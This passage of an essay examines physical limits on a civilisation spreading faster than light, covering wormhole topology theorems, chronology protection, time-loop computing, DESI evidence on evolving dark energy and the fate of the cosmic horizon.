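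Geroch's theorem covers a finite region of space-time between an earlier state of space and a later one. If the region has a consistent direction of time and no gaps or closed timelike curves, both states must have the same topology. Borde's *Topology Change in Classical General Relativity* extends the theorem and gives a proof in which a path runs forward in time from every point of the earlier space. A path that never reached the later space would be trapped in a finite region, so it would have to keep returning arbitrarily close to where it had been, and one could construct a closed timelike curve from it. Without such curves, every path must reach the later space. The paths therefore match the points of the two spaces one to one, so the spaces have the same topology.

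Even if time loops are allowed, making a new wormhole also requires negative energy under Einstein's equations. Tipler proved this for such changes of topology in the 1970s, in a companion theorem that Borde also extends.

However, Tipler claimed too much for Geroch's theorem. The theorem limits how a wormhole could form, but doesn't forbid one that has existed since the start of the universe. *Time machines and quantum theory* notes that it also doesn't rule out creating a wormhole through a singularity, where general relativity breaks down. Some physicists have suggested that space is full of microscopic wormholes that a civilisation might enlarge, though nobody has detected any. The theorem doesn't apply to warp drives, because they leave the topology of space unchanged. Kurzweil was right that wormholes are compatible with general relativity, but the theorem makes it much harder to see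 how anyone could make one.

### Would nature prevent a time loop?

Hawking (1992) conjectured that the laws of physics always prevent closed timelike curves from forming. He called this chronology protection.

Light circulating through the returning wormhole might gain enough energy to wreck it before anyone could use it. When a loop first becomes possible, light can leave the home mouth, enter the approaching one and emerge from the home mouth at the same moment it left. Because the mouths are approaching each other at 99.5 per cent of light speed, each circuit multiplies the light's energy by about 20. After ten circuits, its energy has grown about ten trillion times, and no time has passed outside.

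*The quantum physics of chronology protection* (Visser, 2002) explains why this is not yet a proof. The wormhole also spreads the light like a diverging lens, and in some cases the spreading outweighs the build-up. Quantum fluctuations in empty space produce a similar build-up, but a ring of many wormholes can keep this arbitrarily small. The equations fail at the point where the loop forms, so a full answer needs a theory of quantum gravity. *Closed Timelike Curves, Singularities and Causality* (2021) still lists the conjecture as unproven.

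Even if Hawking is right, chronology protection would restrict faster-than-light travel but not necessarily forbid it, because a civilisation might still be able to use wormholes that it never arranged into a loop.

### What a computer could do with a time loop

If chronology protection fails, computing capacity changes too. Aaronson and Watrous (2008) work out how much in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, using a model by the physicist David Deutsch in which whatever enters a loop in time must match what comes out. This removes the usual paradox of a man who goes back and kills his grandfather, because the probabilities can be consistent even when no definite outcome is. The man is born with probability one half, so he kills his grandfather with probability one half, so he is born with probability one half.

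A computer that could send information back in time could find a secret key without a long search. It would receive a possible key from its own future and test it. If the key were right, the computer would send it back in time unchanged. If it were wrong, the computer would send back the next key on the list. A wrong key would never match the key sent back, so the only consistent history is one in which the computer received the right key from the start. Riedinger's search for an 830-bit key would use all the energy within the cosmic horizon, whereas a computer with a time loop would need to test only one key.

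Aaronson and Watrous prove that such a computer could solve exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems that an ordinary computer can solve, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. One example is whether White can force a win from a given position on a large Go board within a set number of moves. Quantum computers with time loops could solve exactly the same problems.

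The limit exists because an ordinary computer can imitate the loop, slowly, with little extra memory. A loop that holds $p$ bits has $2^p$ possible states, so a computer that applies the loop's step $2^p$ times must have entered a repeating cycle, and it can read the answer from there. A time loop therefore saves time but not memory. Aaronson and Watrous argue that a machine that ran for 10^1000 years and sent the answer back to the start would still have to do all that work. A civilisation that broke causality would still be limited by how much memory it could build, which depends on how much matter and energy it could reach.

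### "If there are ways, they'll be found"

Kurzweil's case for getting round the speed of light relies on intelligence rather than on any of these designs. He argued in 2002 that "if there are ways, they'll be found", because a great enough intelligence can master any mechanism that exists. That is plausible, but it is no evidence that such a mechanism exists. Even the cleverest mathematician will never find the largest prime number, because there isn't one. The chance of getting round the speed of light is the chance that a way exists multiplied by the chance that somebody finds it. Greater intelligence can increase only the second, possibly to near certainty.

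The best defence of Kurzweil is that physics is unfinished. The rule against short wormholes lacks a general proof, no theorem covers every warp drive, and chronology protection can't be settled without a theory of quantum gravity. But a better theory could as easily rule out faster-than-light travel as allow it, and work since 2002 has mostly gone against him. The wormholes that now look most credible take longer to cross than light takes to make the same trip through the space outside, and the warp drive that best satisfies the energy conditions travels slower than light.

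To fill the whole universe in 300 years, as he forecasts, an intelligence would also have to get outside its own future light cone without anyone preparing the route in advance. A wormhole can't make that possible if its far end first has to be carried to the destination, and neither can a warp bubble that needs a prepared route.

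## Whether the cosmic horizon will last

The cosmic horizon exists only if dark energy keeps accelerating the expansion of space for ever, which no law of physics guarantees. Since 2024, a large survey of galaxies has produced evidence that dark energy may be weakening. If it weakens enough, light that leaves today could eventually reach any galaxy.

### The condition for a horizon

Suppose that the scale factor eventually grows as a power of time, $a \propto t^p$. The comoving distance that a signal can still cover is then proportional to

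$$\int_{t_0}^{\infty} \frac{dt}{t^p},$$

which is finite only if $p$ is greater than 1. Expansion of this kind also accelerates only if $p$ is greater than 1, so a horizon and endless acceleration go together. If the universe had always grown this way, the horizon would now lie at $ct_0/(p-1)$. With $p = 1.1$ that is 138 billion light-years, and at $p = 1$ there is no horizon at all.

The power depends on $w$, the ratio of pressure to energy density in whatever dominates the universe. For $w$ above −1,

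$$p = \frac{2}{3(1+w)},$$

so $p$ exceeds 1 only if $w$ is below −1/3. According to Davis, the density of a substance falls as $a^{-3(1+w)}$. The horizon therefore disappears if dark energy eventually thins out at least as fast as $1/a^2$. Acceleration that lasts a few billion years and then stops for good leaves no horizon behind.

### Contact without a horizon

Matter has $w = 0$, which gives $p = 2/3$. Re Fiorentin and Re Fiorentin show that while matter dominated the early universe, the comoving distance light had covered grew as the cube root of the universe's age. In a universe with nothing but matter, that growth never stops. If two galaxies a distance $D$ apart start exchanging signals at age $t_0$, each replying at once, the $n$th signal arrives at age

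$$t_n = t_0\left(1 + \frac{nD}{3ct_0}\right)^3.$$

A matter-only universe with today's expansion rate would be 9.6 billion years old. For a galaxy 28.8 billion light-years away, well beyond the horizon of standard cosmology, the bracket becomes $(1+n)^3$. The first signal therefore arrives when the universe is 8 times its present age, at 77 billion years, and the reply when it is 27 times that age, at 259 billion years. The tenth signal arrives after 13 trillion years. About 20 signals would arrive before stars stop forming, 100 trillion years from now.

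No colony would ever lose contact for good in such a universe, but the wait for each new message would grow roughly as $n^2$.

### What DESI has measured

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps galaxies in three dimensions. Sound waves in the hot early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie about 500 million light-years apart than a little closer or farther apart. Astronomers measure how large that distance appears in different eras to work out how fast space was expanding. They combine the result with measurements of the cosmic microwave background (the radiation left over from the Big Bang) and of Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars of nearly uniform brightness.

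To test whether dark energy changes, they usually fit a straight line,

$$w(a) = w_0 + w_a(1-a),$$

where $w_0$ is the value today and $w_a$ measures the change. A constant dark energy has $w_0 = -1$ and $w_a = 0$. Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *DESI DR2 Results II*, analysed more than 14 million galaxies and quasars and found that the data prefer $w_0$ above −1 and $w_a$ below 0, which means a dark energy that is now weakening.

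The table gives the strength of that preference in sigmas. At 3 sigma, chance alone would produce a deviation this large about once in 370 tries. Physicists normally claim a discovery at 5 sigma, which chance would produce about once in 1.7 million tries.

| Supernovae added to DESI and the microwave background | 2024 release | 2025 release | 2025 release with revised supernovae |
|---|---|---|---|
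| None | 2.6 | 3.1 | – |
| Pantheon+ | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Union3 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Dark Energy Survey | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

The 4.2 sigma result, which attracted the most attention, has shrunk the most. *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program* (2025) recalibrated the supernova measurements and reduced it to 3.2 sigma, equivalent to odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of changing dark energy. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that the supernova results on their own had moved by less than 0.2 sigma. A small correction to one data set can therefore shift the combined result by a whole sigma. *Supernovae Unite* merges two of the data sets into a sample of 2,884 supernovae and gets 3.3 sigma, but a Bayesian test shows only a weak preference for changing dark energy.

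### The dispute over the result

Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, trace the preference to measured distances that differ from standard cosmology's predictions by about 2 per cent. DESI's distances to galaxies whose light left when the universe was half its present size are shorter than predicted, while distances to nearby supernovae are longer. Standard cosmology fits each kind of data well alone, but with a different density of matter.

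Neutrino masses strengthen the case that dark energy is changing. Laboratory experiments show that the masses of the three kinds of neutrino total at least 0.058 electronvolts. Under standard cosmology, which assumes dark energy is constant, the upper limit from the latest cosmological data is 0.048. Allowing dark energy to change raises that limit to 0.129 and removes the conflict.

However, the average value of $w$ is very close to −1, which would be a coincidence if dark energy changes. The straight-line fit also requires $w$ to have been below −1 in the past, meaning that dark energy grew denser as space expanded, which the simplest theories forbid. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) finds that models without this growth still agree with the data to within 2 sigma, so the evidence for recent weakening is stronger than the evidence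 for the earlier growth.

A mistake in a single measurement could also explain much of the signal. Free electrons scattered some of the microwave background on its way to us, and if they scattered slightly more of it than the Planck satellite's data suggest, standard cosmology would again fit better. Supernovae are even harder to calibrate. The cosmologist George Efstathiou argued that the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae disagree with earlier measurements of the same events. Camilleri and colleagues reply that better modelling and a more complete sample account for most of the difference. Another group claimed that supernovae depend on the age of their parent stars, and that after correcting for this, the data show signs that expansion is no longer accelerating. Lahav and Shah report that detailed analysis does not support the claim.

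The rows of the table all use the same galaxies and the same microwave background, and their supernova sets overlap, so they are not independent confirmations. Cortês and Liddle (2025), in *On DESI's DR2 exclusion of ΛCDM*, argued that one can neither pick one of the three supernova results nor average them. In a reanalysis, *A Unified Tracer Analysis of DESI DR2 Baryon Acoustic Oscillations*, Sanders, Seo and colleagues (2026) combined overlapping types of galaxy in a single catalogue and found the same preference, which makes an error in DESI's handling of its galaxies less likely.

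The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans told Schilling (2026, *Dark energy could be fading*) that she was very convinced by the result, but Efstathiou told him that the DESI team's interpretation was probably wrong. Lahav and Shah choose the old Scottish verdict of "Not Proven", which seems right because the signal is about 3 sigma and depends on combining three difficult measurements.

### Why the past cannot settle the future

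Taken literally, the evolving fit removes the horizon. With the rounded values that Lahav and Shah use, $w_0 = -0.75$ and $w_a = -0.85$, acceleration would end in about 6 billion years. Lahav and Shah say that matter will dominate again at that point, but on those values dark energy would still outweigh matter until nearly 60 billion years from now. It would simply be thinning too fast to drive acceleration. Light leaving today would pass the present limit of 16.5 billion light-years about 32 billion years from now and keep going.

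That forecast extends a straight line far beyond the data. All the observations come from times when $a$ was 1 or less, but the horizon depends on future values of $a$. When space has tripled in size, at $a = 3$, the line gives $w = 0.95$. This means a pressure almost as large as the energy density, which there is no known reason to expect.

In many theories, dark energy comes from a field that behaves like a ball rolling slowly down into a valley, with the ball's height representing the field's energy. Observations made while the ball is near the top can show that it is moving, but not how deep the valley is. If the valley floor is above zero, dark energy eventually becomes constant again and the horizon returns. If the floor is at zero, matter comes to dominate and there is no horizon. If it is below zero, the universe collapses.

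Even a tiny remainder of dark energy would restore the horizon. If its density stayed constant at a millionth of today's, the limit would lie more than 500 billion light-years away. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) adds a case in which dark energy regains its strength and tears everything apart.

Better data will help show whether dark energy has changed, which is a narrower question than whether the horizon will last. DESI's full five-year analysis is expected in 2027, according to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*. Lahav and Shah think that about three years of supernova observations from the Rubin Observatory in Chile could take the signal of changing dark energy past 5 sigma if the best-fit values stay where they are, which would establish that it has changed. Even a perfect match to $w = -1$ would not prove that dark energy will stay constant for ever.

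### Would a collapse suit Tipler?

Some models that fit the DESI data end in a collapse. *The Lifespan of Our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) combines a very light field, called an axion, with a negative cosmological constant. In its best fit, expansion stops about 11 billion years from now and the universe ends at an age of about 33 billion years. Gialamas and colleagues study a field with an energy curve like that of the Higgs field. Within that model alone, they find a 93.8 per cent preference for a future with negative dark energy, which may lead to collapse. Lahav and Shah say that the data do not favour the recollapsing universes they consider.

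If the universe eventually collapses, that also limits how far a signal can reach, because it has only a finite time to travel. One of Lahav and Shah's examples has a negative cosmological constant and about four times as much matter as astronomers observe. Its expansion stops at 1.63 times the present size, and a signal sent today covers about 51 billion light-years before the collapse ends about 45 billion years from now. That is three times as far as in standard cosmology.

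These models would not give Tipler the ending he needs. His universe must be closed, whereas fits to the DESI data usually assume flat space. If ours is closed, life could not reach its far side before a collapse 20 billion years from now. For signals to keep crossing during a collapse that is even in all directions, the universe's size would also have to shrink as the remaining time to the power $n$, with $n$ at least 1. Ordinary matter gives a smaller $n$, and a rolling field gives a smaller one still, because the field speeds up as space contracts until nearly all its energy is kinetic, with $w = 1$ and $n = 1/3$. Belinskii and Khalatnikov showed in 1973 that such a field also ends the Mixmaster oscillation, on which Tipler's steering depends, after a finite number of changes of direction.

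### Ord's alternatives

Ord sorts the possibilities by $w$. If $w$ is between −1 and −1/3, expansion keeps accelerating and the number of reachable galaxies stays finite. If $w$ is below −1, the scale factor becomes infinite in a finite time, and the expansion pulls apart clusters, planets and finally atoms. With $w$ fixed at −1.1, this "Big Rip" would come in about 115 billion years, so a civilisation could not wait nearly as long.

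If $w$ lies between −1/3 and 0, a civilisation could reach an unlimited number of galaxies, but Ord doubts that it would gain unlimited resources. Many physicists suspect that most matter eventually decays, so ships arriving late enough would find only scattered particles that might take more energy to collect than they supplied. Other civilisations, however rare, would also arise in an endless universe, and each would probably end up with a finite share.

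If the horizon does not last, the amount of computing a singularity could do could change more than the distance it could spread. In standard cosmology, the horizon's radiation sets a minimum temperature for the sky, and the horizon limits the size of any connected structure. Without a horizon, both limits disappear. Ord thinks it might then just be possible to carry out Dyson's plan, in which life thinks ever more slowly as the universe cools and does an infinite amount of computing with a finite store of energy.

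### Gathering matter before it recedes

A civilisation that expects the horizon to last could try to collect matter first. Gravity holds a mass $M$ together against constant dark energy out to a radius of about

$$r = \left(\frac{GM}{H_\Lambda^2}\right)^{1/3},$$

where $H_\Lambda$ is the final expansion rate, one part in 17.3 billion per year. For a trillion Suns this is 3.6 million light-years. Adding a thousand times more mass extends it only tenfold, so the civilisation would have to bring new stars most of the way home.

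A star that sets out now from a distance $D$ can arrive only if its steady speed, as a fraction of light speed, is at least $D$ divided by 16.5 billion light-years. From 210 million light-years, the edge of Hooper's collecting region, the minimum is 1.3 per cent. This is slightly more than the 1.2 per cent that he calculates for a star like the Sun, and the star could not set out until the collectors had reached it.

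Whole galaxies are harder to move. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, and less than 0.001 per cent of all mass. If all that light became motion, it could push the stars alone to at most 4.5 per cent of light speed, and a galaxy with its gas and dark matter to about 0.45 per cent. At that speed, only galaxies within about 74 million light-years would arrive. Dropping matter into black holes releases 5.7 per cent of its mass as light, enough in principle to reach about a third of light speed, before allowing for propellant.

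The astronomer Abraham Loeb (2018) proposes an easier alternative in *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future*. Gravity has already gathered the equivalent of a thousand Milky Ways into each large cluster of galaxies, so a civilisation could move to one. The Virgo Cluster is about 54 million light-years away, and reaching it would require only 0.33 per cent of light speed. For a civilisation that mainly wants fuel, Hooper's project therefore seems a poor use of starlight. If dark energy fades completely, neither journey is urgent.

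### Limits that stay in every case

Space expands by about two parts in 100 million over 300 years, so the fate of dark energy does not affect Kurzweil's forecast. It also does not affect the light cage limit at growth rates of 1 per cent a year or more, or the time a signal takes to cross the Milky Way.

Gathering matter together does not remove the delay either. Ord takes everything within half the horizon distance, about 2 billion galaxies, as a generous upper limit on what a civilisation could bring to one place in standard cosmology. Including dark matter, its mass is roughly 2.7 × 10^21 times that of the Sun. Light would still take 1.7 billion years to cross this matter if it were packed as tightly as possible without becoming a black hole.
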